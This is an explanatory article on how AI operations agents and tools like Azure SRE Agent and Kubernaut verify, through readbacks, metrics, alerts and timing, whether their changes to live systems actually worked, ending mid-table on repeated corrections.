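# How AI agents check from system metrics whether their actions on live systems worked

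## What does it mean to verify an action by metrics?

In post-action verification, an AI agent, or a separate program working beside it, reads measurements from a running system to decide whether a change the agent just made had the intended effect. An AI agent here is a program that uses a large language model to choose commands, runs them through software tools and reads the results. Some companies now use such agents to operate online services, where they restart stuck programs, change configuration values and return services to an earlier release. The agents do this on live systems, meaning systems that serve real users or do real work while the agent changes them.

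The agent diagnoses the fault, acts on it, and verifies the result. Microsoft gives an example in its documentation for Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent, a commercial agent that helps keep cloud services running. An alert reports high memory use on a program called prod-api. The agent finds that memory use has climbed to 94% over about two hours. It finds no recent release that could explain the climb, but it does find that a restart resolved a similar incident in January. An engineer approves a restart. The agent then checks memory use again, finds it at 42%, and reports the incident as resolved.

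An agent should be careful about concluding from a memory reading of 42% that a problem is resolved, because restarting a program empties its memory regardless of what had filled it.

### The measurements

A running system produces data about itself, called telemetry, which includes metrics, logs and traces. A metric is a number about the system recorded repeatedly over time, such as errors per minute. A log is a written record of individual events. A trace records the path of one request through every program that handles it. *Monitoring*, a chapter in Google's guidance on reliability, describes metrics and structured logs as the two sources best suited to basic monitoring needs.

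A large service can produce thousands of metrics, most of which reveal little about how well it works for its users. Engineers therefore choose a few metrics that show this, called service level indicators (SLIs). A common SLI is the share of requests that succeed. Google's *Service Level Objectives* stresses that an SLI needs a careful definition. For example, a success rate that leaves out requests that never reached the server will look normal during an outage. A service level objective (SLO) is the value that an SLI must meet over a stated period. In a white paper on operations, Google gives 99.5% uptime as an example and ties every SLO to something users care about, such as availability or response delay.

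An alert notifies a person or an agent when a metric crosses a threshold. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* says a monitoring system should show what is broken (the symptom) and why (the cause), and an alert can be based on either. For example, the symptom might be that customers cannot pay, and a possible cause is that a program has run out of memory. An alert based only on the program's memory can clear while customers still cannot pay.

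### One action, four claims

In a made-up example, an online shop's checkout service handles 3,000 requests a minute. Normally 0.1% of them fail, or three a minute. The shop's limit is 1%, or 30 a minute. One afternoon the error rate climbs to 10%, or 300 failures a minute.

The service keeps a pool of open database connections that requests borrow and return, because opening a new connection for every request would be slow. The agent sees requests timing out while they wait for a free connection, so it raises the pool size from 20 connections to 40 on each copy of the service. Afterwards it could make any of four claims, which are easy to confuse.

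The weakest claim is that the system accepted the command. The configuration tool returned no error, so the request was well formed and the agent had permission to make it. The new setting may still not take effect, or may not last. Many programs read their settings only at start-up, so the stored value can be 40 while the running copies keep using 20. A deployment tool may also restore the old value a few minutes later, because its master copy of the configuration still has 20.

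To check whether the setting changed, the agent does a state readback, which means reading the setting again, preferably from the running program rather than the file it just wrote. Even if the readback returns 40, the component can be unhealthy. Ten copies of the service with 40 connections each will try to open 400 database connections, up from 200, and a database with a limit of 300 will refuse the rest. Some copies may then crash and restart in a loop.

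Now suppose that the database has room for more connections. Every copy is running, no request waits for a connection, and memory and processor load look normal. The component is healthy, but 10% of customers' payments may still be failing. This can happen if connections had run short because each request held one while waiting for an outside payment provider that had stopped answering. With a larger pool, the same requests get a connection, call the provider and time out.

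The SLI shows whether the users' problem has gone. The share of failed checkouts has to fall from 10% to below 1%, and ideally to near 0.1%. The weaker checks are still needed, because the SLI can improve even when those checks fail. For example, the payment provider may recover by itself a minute after the agent's command, with the pool still at 20. An agent that looked only at the error rate would credit its change for the recovery, but a readback would show that the change never took effect.

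An agent can easily check that a component is healthy without checking that the original problem is fixed. Microsoft's page on the run modes of Azure SRE Agent includes a sample report in which the agent finds an application running slowly, restarts it, and adds that memory usage is now normal. An engineer who received this report could not tell whether the application had become any faster. The sample is only a short message in a manual, though, and the product may check more than the message shows.

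### Right and wrong verdicts

A check that returns either success or failure has four possible outcomes. In the table, "worked" means the action itself produced the intended effect, so a recovery that would have happened anyway does not count.

| Verdict | The action worked | The action did not work |
|---|---|---|
| Success | True success: the incident closes, at the cost of the time that the check took | False success: the fault continues or stays hidden, and people stop looking for it |
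| Failure | False failure: the agent undoes a good repair, adds needless changes or wakes an engineer for nothing | True failure: the incident stays open, and the agent or a person tries something else |

The two kinds of error seldom cost the same. Suppose that after a false success nobody looks at the checkout service for 30 minutes. At 300 failures a minute, 9,000 requests fail. After a false failure, suppose that the agent reverses a repair that worked, the errors return, and three minutes pass before it puts the larger pool back. That costs 900 failed requests. Let p be the probability, given everything the agent has read, that the action worked. Declaring success then costs on average (1 − p) × 9,000 failed requests, and declaring failure costs p × 900. Success is the cheaper verdict only if

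p > 9,000 / (9,000 + 900) ≈ 0.91.

On these figures, an agent that is 80% sure of its repair should not yet close the incident. The threshold depends on the action. Where undoing a change is itself dangerous, as it can be after a switch to a standby database, wrongly declaring failure may be the worse mistake, which would lower the threshold. The agent can also return a verdict of inconclusive, meaning that the evidence supports neither success nor failure, and keep checking the metrics.

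If an agent wrongly records an action as a success, that record can also mislead it in later incidents. In Microsoft's example, the agent recommended a restart partly because it remembered that one had worked in January. The return of the same symptom gives some reason to doubt that it had. The first restart may have freed memory without fixing whatever was filling it.

### Where the idea comes from

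The principle is feedback control, and the usual example is a thermostat. It measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the desired value, switches the heating on or off, and then measures again to check the effect.

Computer scientists applied the principle to managing software in the early 2000s. IBM warned in a 2001 manifesto that computing systems were becoming too complex for people to manage. IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003) described systems that would manage themselves once administrators had given them high-level objectives. IBM called this autonomic computing. Huebscher and McCann, in their survey of the field, trace the term to the autonomic nervous system, which regulates breathing and pupil size without conscious attention.

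In the standard design, a manager program is built around the system it manages. IBM Research's *Autonomic Computing Research Challenges* (2005) describes four functions of the manager (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) that share a store of knowledge. In *Distributed Control Loop Patterns*, a paper on self-managing distributed applications, the manager watches for symptoms through sensors, works out what change is needed, plans it and executes it, in a repeating cycle.

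This loop has no separate verification stage and doesn't need one, because the next round of monitoring picks up the effect of the last action. The manager never stops monitoring, so it never has to report that it has finished. An agent handling an incident does have to report this, and once the incident closes, attention moves elsewhere. A wrong reading that a control loop would have corrected in its next cycle can then go uncorrected for hours.

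Software teams use a similar check when they release new versions. In a staged or "canary" release, engineers send a small share of the traffic to the new version, compare its errors and delays with those of the old one, and then widen the release or roll it back. The old version runs at the same time and under the same conditions, so the check has a baseline, which a thermostat lacks. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model agents in network and IT operations, describes the same safeguard for an agent's own changes. In its example, an agent responds to a service that slowed down after a routine deployment, and any action that alters the system must pass policy checks and a canary rollout with rollback triggers.

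### How far agents act and verify in 2026

Bilal and colleagues classify operational agents by level of autonomy. Each level specifies which tools the agent may use to read, which it may use to make changes, and which gates it cannot bypass. The levels range from an assistant that only retrieves and summarises to a controller that continuously submits changes and verifies the results. In their review of work up to late August 2026, they found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose. The evidence became much less complete as systems approached configuration changes and closed-loop operation, where verification matters most.

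Azure SRE Agent can operate at several levels of autonomy, depending on how a customer sets it up. It starts with read-only permission. Customers can let it run almost any command on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, but the software blocks deletions and all commands to the store that holds passwords and keys. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change to the infrastructure and waits for an administrator to approve it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, and suggests that customers watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks before letting it act alone on patterns they always approve. Despite this advice, a new incident response plan (the configuration that governs how the agent handles incoming incidents) starts in Autonomous mode unless someone changes it, although the agent's general default is Review.

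In Review mode, a human approves the action, but the agent judges whether it worked. In the restart at 3:47, for example, the engineer's role ended with the approval. The agent records the exact operation, its time, its trigger and its result, so people can audit them later. Microsoft describes the recorded result as success or failure "with post-action verification". Microsoft does not specify on that page which metrics the agent checks or how long the agent waits before reading them, and mentions no third value for an inconclusive check.

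When Microsoft made the product generally available in March 2026, it reported more than 1,300 agents deployed across its own services and more than 35,000 incidents mitigated. The announcement does not define "mitigated" or say what share of incidents recurred, so the number can't serve as a success rate. Many customers outside Microsoft are more careful. A post on Microsoft's *azure sre agent* blog reports that teams are comfortable letting the agent read logs and metrics but more cautious about letting it act on their servers, and that they typically start with investigation only. The version Microsoft has since added to Azure Container Apps, a service for running packaged applications, can propose fixes but cannot change anything.

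Alex Palcuie, who works at Anthropic keeping its Claude models available to users, spoke at the QCon conference in London in March 2026. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, he said that Claude does not currently fix its own incidents. He did call the model superhuman at gathering signals, since it can query every source of metrics in parallel and read logs as fast as they arrive. Borrowing the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars, he put current practice at level 3, where people and AI respond to an incident together.

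Palcuie says Claude is held back by confusing correlation with cause. Anthropic's servers cache intermediate results so that they don't have to reprocess the whole text for every new word. When the cache fails, the servers must redo that work. On the graphs, requests roughly double when the errors appear, and every time Palcuie asked Claude about this, it concluded that demand had risen and the service needed more servers. He corrected it six or seven times. He said he could add the lesson to the model's standing instructions, but it would still go wrong in the other 99 situations. The same weakness affects verification. Adding servers might well reduce the errors for a while, and an agent that had misread the cause would take the drop as proof that it was right.

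To avoid part of the difficulty, he advises that when the model identifies a recent release as the likely cause and rolling it back is easy, engineers roll it back and check whether errors have fallen. This is faster than arguing about the cause first.

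## What are the parts of a post-action check?

A check usually begins with a state readback, since a setting that never changed cannot have repaired anything. The agent needs to know in advance what the readback should return. Programmers call this a postcondition, meaning a condition that must be true once an action has finished. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, write it as a function C of S′, the state of the system after the action. C(S′) is 1 if the state shows all the expected effects of the action, fully and correctly, and 0 otherwise. When an agent adds an invoice to a table, for example, the postcondition is

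C(S′) = [the row exists] ∧ [its invoice number matches] ∧ [its amount matches]

where ∧ means "and". A check of the first term alone would accept a row with the wrong amount. For the checkout service, the postcondition could be that all ten running copies report a pool size of 40. Software can't work this out from the command alone, so someone who knows the system has to write a postcondition for each kind of action.

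### Why the tool's response is not enough

Mansoor and colleagues call a tool call atomic if its response faithfully reports how the state changed. They list four ways in which real tools fall short of this:

- Timeout after dispatch: the server carries out the action, but the response arrives too late or never, so the agent sees an error.
- Delayed visibility: the action worked, but the agent reads a copy of the data that the update has not reached yet.
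- Partial success: only some of the effects occur, and the tool may still report success.
- Stale conflict: another program changed the record after the agent last looked at it, so the action fails.

The proposed remedy is a wrapper, a layer of code between the agent and its tools. When a response is ambiguous, the wrapper waits briefly and then runs a verifier that reads the state without altering it. If the verifier returns true, the wrapper reports success and does not repeat the action. If it returns false, the wrapper repeats the action with an idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request and apply it only once. If it returns unknown, the wrapper checks again if it has attempts left.

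The experiment compared this wrapper with an agent that retried after errors without checking first. Both used Google's Gemini Flash-Lite in a simulated environment with two tasks. In one, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to update an invoice row and create a matching record. The simulator injected all four kinds of fault at three levels, with the probability of a timeout rising from 5% to 20% to 35%. The experiment ran each combination of task, level and method 25 times, for a total of 300 runs. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent repeated an action it should have taken only once.

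| Task | Fault level | Retry without looking | With the wrapper | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 20% | 0% | 0.0502 |
| Activate customer | Medium | 44% | 16% | 0.0622 |
| Activate customer | High | 72% | 20% | 0.0005 |
| Record invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 0.0040 |
| Record invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 0.0157 |
| Record invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 0.0002 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Mansoor and colleagues write in their summary that the reduction is significant in all settings, but two of their six p-values are slightly above the usual limit of 0.05, though the overall pattern is still clear. The effect on task success was less consistent. Success rose from 64% to 100% on the customer task at the high fault level, but on the invoice task it was at least 96% for both methods throughout.

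In a further run, on the customer task at the medium level, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with about 72% for the full wrapper and 58% for the baseline. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the readback. The baseline was a weak comparison, though, because its instructions were to retry without checking the state. A good agent without that instruction might have checked unprompted.

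The published algorithm runs the verifier only when the response is ambiguous. It accepts an explicit success response without checking it, so it would miss a partial success that the tool reports as a full one. An agent that has changed a live system should therefore read the state back even when the tool reports success. The final state also does not always show what the agent did to reach it. At the high fault level, the wrapped agent completed the customer task in all 25 runs but duplicated an effect in five of them.

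### When a readback is enough

If an action is meant to put a record or setting into a certain state, such as adding an invoice, withdrawing a user's access or replacing an expired certificate, a readback can be enough to show whether it worked. The agent may have to wait until the change is visible everywhere, but the action has worked once every term of the postcondition is true.

Other actions change a setting to change how the system behaves. For example, an agent might enlarge a connection pool so that payments succeed, or add servers so that pages load faster. The agent can't read the resulting latency (the time a request takes) from the configuration. Latency differs between requests and varies with load, so one fast page after the change is little evidence that it worked. The agent has to measure many requests and compare the results with a reference point.

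*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends an explicit acceptance criterion for recovery, because a completed command does not show that the system has recovered. It also recommends separate records for the diagnosis, the proposed change, the authorised execution and the verified recovery. An auditor can then see whether anyone checked for recovery or only inferred it from the execution.

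### The parts of a metric check

A metric check needs more decisions than a readback does, and the agent should make all of them before it acts. An agent that chooses its evidence afterwards can nearly always find some that suggests the action worked, because it has dozens of metrics to choose from. Among 20 metrics unrelated to the repair, perhaps half will have moved in the right direction anyway. The agent can also stop reading the metrics when they happen to look good.

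The table sets out a plan for the checkout service, where 10% of requests fail and the agent is about to enlarge the connection pool. The database now has room for 500 connections. All numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Value for the checkout service |
|---|---|
| Expected effect and size | The share of failed checkouts falls from 10% to below 1% |
| Baseline | 10% in the ten minutes before the action; 0.1% at the same hour on normal days |
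| Guardrail metrics | 95% of requests finish within 500 ms; the database has fewer than 450 open connections |
| Stabilization window | 2 minutes, while the ten copies restart with the new setting |
| Observation window | The following 8 minutes, or about 24,000 requests |
| Decision rule | Success if failures stay below 1% in every minute and no guardrail breaks; failure if they average 1% or more, or a guardrail breaks; otherwise inconclusive |
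| Deadline | 20 minutes after the action, when an engineer takes over if there is no verdict |
| Missing data | More than one missing minute makes the verdict inconclusive |

A check needs to state how large the expected effect is, because almost any repair can produce some improvement. If a service handles 3,000 requests a minute and its failure rate falls from 10% to 8%, the metric has improved, but 240 requests a minute still fail.

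The plan has two baselines. Readings from the incident show whether anything has changed since the action, and readings from normal days show whether the service is back to its usual condition. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair faults in test systems, sets its limits by measuring each healthy system once, before any agent attempts a repair, so the agents' results can't influence the limits.

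Guardrail metrics measure the harm the action could plausibly cause. A larger pool puts more load on the database, so the plan includes the number of open database connections and the latency customers experience.

During the stabilization window the agent ignores the metrics, because restarting copies may fail requests for reasons unrelated to the repair. It bases its verdict only on metrics from the observation window. The two windows together take 10 minutes, so the 20-minute deadline leaves time for a second observation window if the first is inconclusive.

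One of two common ways to combine several metrics in a decision rule is to set a limit for each metric and require the system to meet them all. *Incident-Arena* does this with two gates, and a repair must pass both. The outcome gate measures goodput, latency and error rate under fresh traffic for a fixed period after the repair. The safety gate tests, among other things, whether the repair survives a restart or a return of the fault's trigger, and whether the agent stayed within its permitted scope. *From Sensors to Silicon* (Darvishi, 2026) uses a similar rule for small devices that process sensor data and repair themselves. The device must meet every limit over a preset window, so saving energy, for instance, cannot make up for slow responses.

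The other way is to score each metric and take a weighted average. This gives a single number that makes repairs easy to rank, but a good score on one metric can cancel out a bad score on another.

Missing data needs its own rule because software can easily treat it as a sign of success. A program that has crashed reports no errors, and a graph that draws missing readings as zero will show an error rate of zero. *Incident-Arena* fails any repair for which evidence is missing or malformed. Under the guidance for scientific facilities, the monitoring system should not report an agent as healthy if the agent keeps running but can no longer collect evidence.

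### How Kubernaut checks a repair

Kubernaut (2026) is an open-source platform that repairs faults in Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of servers. When an alert fires, a language-model agent investigates the cause and selects a repair workflow from a catalogue. Kubernaut then runs the workflow or hands the incident to a person. According to the documentation for version 1.4, a separate program called the Effectiveness Monitor carries out the post-action check, using fixed rules rather than a language model.

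As Kubernaut's *Effectiveness Assessment* explains, the orchestrator, the program that coordinates each repair, creates an assessment when a workflow ends. It does this even if the workflow failed, since an early step such as a restart may have cured the fault before a later step went wrong. The assessment then passes through these phases:

1. *Pending*: the monitor has not yet picked up the assessment.
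2. *WaitingForPropagation*: the monitor waits for other software to apply the change. Kubernaut skips this phase if the workflow changes the target directly.
3. *Stabilizing*: the monitor waits for the stabilization window to pass.
4. *Assessing*: the monitor reads the system and scores each component of the check.
5. *Completed* or *Failed*: here "Failed" means that the monitor could not finish, for example because the target no longer exists. It does not mean that the repair failed.

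The propagation phase exists because many companies keep their configuration in a central repository, and a tool copies it to the servers every few minutes. According to Kubernaut's *Async Propagation*, the default allowance is three minutes for such a tool and one minute for an operator, a program that manages one kind of resource. If both apply, their delays are added to the five-minute stabilization window, so the monitor starts to assess after nine minutes.

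The five minutes are the orchestrator's default. The monitor has its own stabilization window setting, with a default of 30 seconds, but Kubernaut's *Configuration Reference* says the monitor only logs this value. It enforces the delay that the orchestrator puts into each assessment, so shortening the monitor's setting in version 1.4 does not produce faster verdicts. In version 1.1, Kubernaut's *Effectiveness Monitoring* described the two settings as separate waits.

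*Effectiveness Assessment* gives the default deadline as five minutes in one table and 30 minutes in another, and the *Configuration Reference* gives five. A five-minute deadline would expire just as the stabilization window ended. The monitor extends the deadline when the scheduled checks would otherwise fall after it, but anyone who relies on these values should set them explicitly. None of the documented settings specifies how long the readings must stay good, so the check has no clear observation window.

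### The four components and the score

The monitor examines four components. Three contribute to a weighted score, and the fourth can override it. In the table below, a pod is the smallest unit Kubernetes runs, typically one copy of a program.

| Component | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 40% | 1 if all pods are ready without restarts; 0.75 if all are ready but some restarted; 0.5 if only some are ready; 0.25 if all are ready but Kubernetes killed one for using too much memory; 0 if none is ready or one keeps crashing |
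| Alert | 35% | 1 if the original alert has stopped firing; 0 if it is still firing |
| Metrics | 25% | Average improvement, from 0 to 1 |
| Specification | None | Sets the total to 0 if another party changed the target during the assessment |

If a component has no score, the monitor's data store divides that component's weight among the others in proportion to their own weights. Without the alert component, for example, health counts for about 62% and metrics for about 38%.

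The specification check is Kubernaut's nearest equivalent to a state readback. Before and after the repair, Kubernaut computes a hash (a short code that changes whenever the content changes) of the target's specification and the configuration files it refers to. The two hashes normally differ when the repair edited the specification. If someone else changes the specification after the stabilization window begins, Kubernaut treats this as drift and sets the score to 0, because the readings no longer describe the repair alone. The check does not establish that the new value is right or that the running program uses it. Kubernaut's *Effectiveness Monitoring* adds that the hash leaves out passwords and other secrets, so it cannot detect changes to them.

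The documentation is not fully consistent about drift. One passage counts a change in a configuration file as drift whenever the rest of the specification stayed the same. Read literally, this means a successful repair that only restored an old configuration file would score 0.

For the metrics component, the monitor compares readings from before and after the repair. If a lower value is better, as with errors, the improvement is

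(pre − post) / pre

and if a higher value is better it is (post − pre) / pre. The monitor clamps each result to the range from 0 to 1, which means that it replaces negative results with 0 and results above 1 with 1. It then takes the average.

By default, the baseline comes from the 30 minutes before the orchestrator created the assessment. This period can include readings from both before and during the incident. Suppose errors ran at 0.1% for 20 minutes and then at 5% for ten. If the monitor averaged the whole period, the baseline would be about 1.7%. A repair that brought errors down to 1% would then score 0.42, but it would score 0.8 if the baseline were the incident's 5% error rate.

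The formula also measures only the change and does not compare the result with a target. Suppose a service normally handles 3,000 requests a minute, falls to 300 in an incident and recovers to 600 after a repair. The improvement is (600 − 300) / 300 = 1, which is a perfect score even though the service is working at a fifth of its normal rate.

### A worked example

Suppose that Kubernaut has repaired a service and all its pods are ready, with no restarts. The alert has cleared. Errors have fallen from 5% to 1%, but latency has risen from 400 to 600 ms. The scores are:

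- health: 1
- alert: 1
- errors: (5 − 1) / 5 = 0.8
- latency: (400 − 600) / 400 = −0.5, which clamping turns into 0

The metrics component is the average of 0.8 and 0, or 0.4. The total is

0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.85.

This looks like a good repair with room for improvement. Nothing in the number shows that every customer may now be waiting longer than during the incident. The total would be the same if latency had not changed, or if it had risen tenfold:

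| Latency after the repair | Total with clamping | Total without clamping |
|---|---|---|
| 400 ms (unchanged) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 600 ms | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 4,000 ms | 0.85 | −0.28 |

Without clamping, one extreme reading can outweigh everything else, as the last row shows, so a brief spike in an unimportant metric could ruin the score of a sound repair. But the formula suits only metrics that the repair should improve. A guardrail metric is meant to stay where it was, and Kubernaut gives it 0 when it does, the same score as for a severe deterioration. It would be better to take latency out of the average and give it its own limit. With a limit of 500 ms, the repair in the example would fail.

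Even a much lower score would not have changed the recorded outcome, because the orchestrator does not use the score to decide it. It looks only at the alert:

| State of the alert check | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The alert is still firing | Inconclusive |
| The alert has cleared | Remediated |
| The monitor could not reach the alert service | Remediated |
| The operator has switched the alert check off | Remediated |

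The outcome in the example is therefore "Remediated". It would be the same if the alert had cleared but every pod were down. This can happen because an alert on a program's error rate may clear when no copy of the program is left to report errors. Kubernaut also uses "Inconclusive" more narrowly than usual, to mean that the alert is still firing, which is closer to a failed result than an uncertain one.

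The score can still affect later incidents, because Kubernaut stores it and shows it to the language model. In one documented case of a memory leak, a score of 0 led the agent to reject the same repair the next time. For version 1.5, Kubernaut's *What's Next* describes an optional check that would bring the assessment closer to what users experience. It would replace the default health check with a pass-or-fail test of latency, error rate and order throughput against the service's SLOs. The plans do not mention changing the rule that derives the outcome from the alert.

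### When the alert service cannot be reached

Kubernaut's outcome rule is "fail-open", meaning that it lets things proceed when a check cannot run. If the alert service is unreachable in the worked example, the weight of the missing component moves to the other two and the score falls to about 0.77, but the outcome is still "Remediated". If all the pods were also crashing and no metric had improved, the score would be 0 and the outcome would still be "Remediated".

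One argument for this default is that a failure of the alert service is not evidence against the repair. If Kubernaut recorded "Inconclusive" whenever the alert service failed, one monitoring fault could affect every repair made while it lasted. Kubernaut delays and eventually blocks further attempts after repeated inconclusive outcomes, so it might stop repairing services during a large incident, when they most need it. If Kubernaut wrongly records "Remediated" and the fault is still there when the alert service returns, the alert should fire again and start a new repair. Operators can also detect the monitoring problem, because Kubernaut counts the monitor's failed calls to outside services and its expired assessments.

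The drawback of closing an incident when the alert can't be checked is that the record then shows a recovery nobody observed. In the earlier checkout service example, closing the incident was the better choice only if the probability that the repair had worked was above about 91%. Without the alert, and with a rule that ignores the pods and the metrics, operators can estimate that probability only from how often such repairs usually work, and few could show that it is above 91%. The check is also most likely to be unavailable when a repair is most likely to have failed, because the network fault that cuts off the alert service may also be causing the incident.

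Kubernaut's *Configuration Reference* lists the connections to the metrics store and the alert service as disabled by default, while *Effectiveness Assessment* lists them as enabled. If the *Configuration Reference* is right, an operator who installs Kubernaut without changing these settings will see "Remediated" after every completed assessment, regardless of what happened to the service.

*Incident-Arena*, by contrast, marks a repair as failed when evidence is missing. This does little harm in a benchmark, where the agent loses one point for a false failure, but on a live system it could lead the agent to undo a good repair. For most services it would be better to record the outcome as unverified, leave the repair in place and check again when the alert service returns. Kubernaut could do this without blocking further repairs, as long as it did not count unverified outcomes towards its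 limit on repeated failures.

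## How long must the agent wait for a metric to respond?

After a repair, several delays pass before the agent's metrics show an improvement. The change has to spread to every running copy of the program, and the system then has to recover, for example by working through the requests that piled up during the fault. The monitoring software has to collect new readings and average them. If the agent relies on an alert, the alert also has to clear. An agent that judges too early can reject a repair that worked or accept one that failed, since some faults take hours to return.

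The agent can often measure how long a change takes to spread instead of relying on a fixed allowance like Kubernaut's. For the checkout service, it could read the pool size on all ten copies every few seconds and start the stabilization window once they all show 40.

### Delays in the measurements

Monitoring software reads ("scrapes") each program's metrics at intervals. Prometheus, a widely used open-source monitoring program, does this every minute by default, according to its *Configuration* manual page. It evaluates its alert rules on a separate one-minute cycle, so a rule can use readings that are almost a minute old. If readings tend to arrive late, operators can set an offset so that the rules use slightly older data. The rules then have complete data, but they detect every change later by the length of the offset.

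Averaging usually adds more delay than scraping. Many alert rules use an average over several minutes so that one bad minute doesn't trigger an alert. The first example in Prometheus' *Alerting rules* compares a five-minute mean of request latency with a limit of half a second. Just after a repair, most of the readings in such an average are from before the repair.

Suppose that a repair takes full effect at once, that traffic is constant, and that the error rate drops from e0 to e1. The metric is an average over the last W minutes. After t minutes, the window holds t minutes of new readings and W − t minutes of old ones, so the average is

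A(t) = [(W − t) × e0 + t × e1] / W.

Setting A(t) equal to the limit θ gives the time at which the average reaches it:

t = W(e0 − θ) / (e0 − e1).

For the checkout service, errors drop from 10% to 0.1% and the limit is 1%. With a five-minute window, t = 5 × 9 / 9.9, or about 4.5 minutes. Until then, an agent that reads the average would return a false failure, although customers can already pay. The delay is longer after a worse incident. If errors had been at 2%, the average would take 2.6 minutes to reach the limit, and at 50% it would take 4.9 minutes. If traffic doubles after the repair because customers return, the new readings carry more weight and the wait falls from 4.5 to about 4.2 minutes.

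A trailing average could produce a wrong result under the plan for the checkout service, which has a two-minute stabilization window followed by eight minutes of observation. Suppose errors stay at 10% while the copies restart, and the repair works completely from the end of the second minute. The eight readings should all be 0.1%. If the agent's query returns a five-minute average instead, the readings are about 8.0%, 6.0%, 4.1% and 2.1%, followed by four of 0.1%. Their mean is 2.6%, so the decision rule returns failure even though the repair worked completely.

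To avoid this, the agent can count failed and total requests separately for each minute, or average only the readings taken after the stabilization window. But averages over shorter periods are noisier. The software also needs at least two readings of a counter to calculate a rate, so a one-minute window may contain too few if the software scrapes the counter once a minute.

### Alerts that outlast the fault

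An alert can keep firing after its metric has returned to normal. In Prometheus, the *keep_firing_for* setting controls how long an alert stays active after its condition ends, and the example rule sets it to five minutes. This prevents the alert from switching on and off repeatedly, or from clearing only because data is missing.

A companion program called Alertmanager sends the notifications. By default, it checks each group of alerts for changes every five minutes, as Prometheus' *Configuration* for Alertmanager explains, so the message that an alert has resolved can arrive up to five minutes late. The five-minute *resolve_timeout* described on the same page doesn't affect alerts from Prometheus, because they always include an end time.

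If the checkout service had an alert with these settings, the delays after a complete repair would be roughly as follows.

| Step | Delay |
|---|---|
| The software collects a new reading | Up to 1 minute |
| The five-minute average falls below 1% | 4.5 minutes |
| The software evaluates the alert rule again | Up to 1 minute |
| The *keep_firing_for* period ends | 5 minutes |
| Alertmanager sends the message | Up to 5 minutes |
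| Total | 9.5 to 16.5 minutes |

An agent can avoid the last delay by querying Alertmanager for active alerts, as Kubernaut does. If the agent reads the error counts itself, it only has to wait for a new reading.

Kubernaut also allows for alerts that clear late. If the repaired program's pods are healthy but the alert is still firing, the monitor treats the alert as left over from a fault that has gone, and keeps checking until the alert clears or the deadline passes. This prevents some false failures, but the fault may still be present. For example, when the payment provider stops responding, all ten copies of the checkout service can be healthy while 10% of payments fail. If the alert never clears, Kubernaut still records "Remediated" unless the monitor counts the alert as checked.

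The agent would do better to calculate when the alert should clear. With the settings in the table, the alert should stop firing within about 12 minutes of a complete repair. If it is still firing after that, the agent should suspect that the fault remains.

Alerts can also make a failed action look successful. Without a *keep_firing_for* period, an alert clears the first time its condition is evaluated as false, so a brief dip in errors can clear it. A rule can also require the condition to last for some time before the alert fires, such as ten minutes in Prometheus's example. With that rule, if the fault returns just after the alert clears, the alert will not fire for the next ten minutes. Prometheus lists it as "pending" during this time, so a checker should look for pending alerts as well as firing ones.

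### The time a system needs to recover

Even if the measurements had no delay, they could show a system that is still recovering. Take a made-up service that resizes images. It receives λ = 1,000 jobs a second and can process μ = 1,200. A fault reduces its capacity to 800 jobs a second for five minutes, which leaves a backlog of B = 60,000 jobs. The agent then restores full capacity. New jobs keep arriving, so the service can use only its spare capacity of μ − λ to clear the backlog. This takes

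B / (μ − λ) = 60,000 / (1,200 − 1,000) = 300 seconds.

Two minutes after the repair, 36,000 jobs are still in the queue and a new job waits 30 seconds. An agent that judged the repair by latency at that point might undo it. An agent that divided the backlog by the full capacity of 1,200 jobs per second would expect the queue to clear in only 50 seconds.

A 10% rise in arrivals, to 1,100 a second, doubles the drain time to ten minutes. At 1,200 a second, the backlog never shrinks. An agent should therefore calculate the drain time from the current arrival rate, and recalculate it if traffic changes.

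Queue length responds well before latency returns to normal. In the example, the queue shrinks by 200 jobs every second, so after 30 seconds it should be down to 54,000. If it is still growing then, the agent can tell, without waiting five minutes, that the service does not have enough capacity for its current load.

### Faults that return after the check

A check can also end too soon to catch a fault that returns. Kubernaut's documentation describes a program called ml-worker, which Kubernetes killed for reaching its memory limit of 64 MiB (a MiB is about a million bytes). The language model chose to double the limit to 128 MiB. But the program was leaking 8 MiB a second, so it reached the new limit in 16 seconds instead of 8, and Kubernetes killed it again.

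The default stabilization window of five minutes was long enough to catch the fault's quick return, and the repair scored 0. In the next investigation, the model rejected every available workflow because a higher memory limit cannot fix a leak, and Kubernaut passed the incident to a person. The two rounds took about eight minutes.

A slower leak would pass the same check. Suppose a program has a memory limit of 4 GiB and leaks 10 MiB a minute. It would take almost seven hours to fill its memory after a restart. Five minutes after the restart, it has leaked 50 MiB, around 1% of the limit. All its pods are ready, and a memory alert has cleared. The 42% reading in Microsoft's example has the same weakness, because memory use had taken about two hours to climb before the restart.

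To estimate when such a fault will return, the agent needs the rate of growth as well as the current level:

time left = (limit − current use) / growth per minute.

A restart lowers current memory use and a larger limit allows more of it, but neither changes how fast it grows. The slow leak adds 300 MiB in half an hour, which should be visible on a graph. Healthy programs also use more memory at first as they load data, so growth in the first few minutes is weak evidence of a leak, and the agent has to check whether it continues.

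### Acting again too soon

An agent can correct the same fault twice if it responds to a bad reading before the effect of its previous action shows up in the metric. Suppose a service needs ten servers and has six. Each minute, the agent uses the load to calculate how many servers are missing or surplus, and adds or removes that number. The servers start and stop instantly, but the load readings are a minute old.

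| Minute | Servers running | Servers implied by the reading | Agent's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | +4 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| 2 | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | 14 | −4 |
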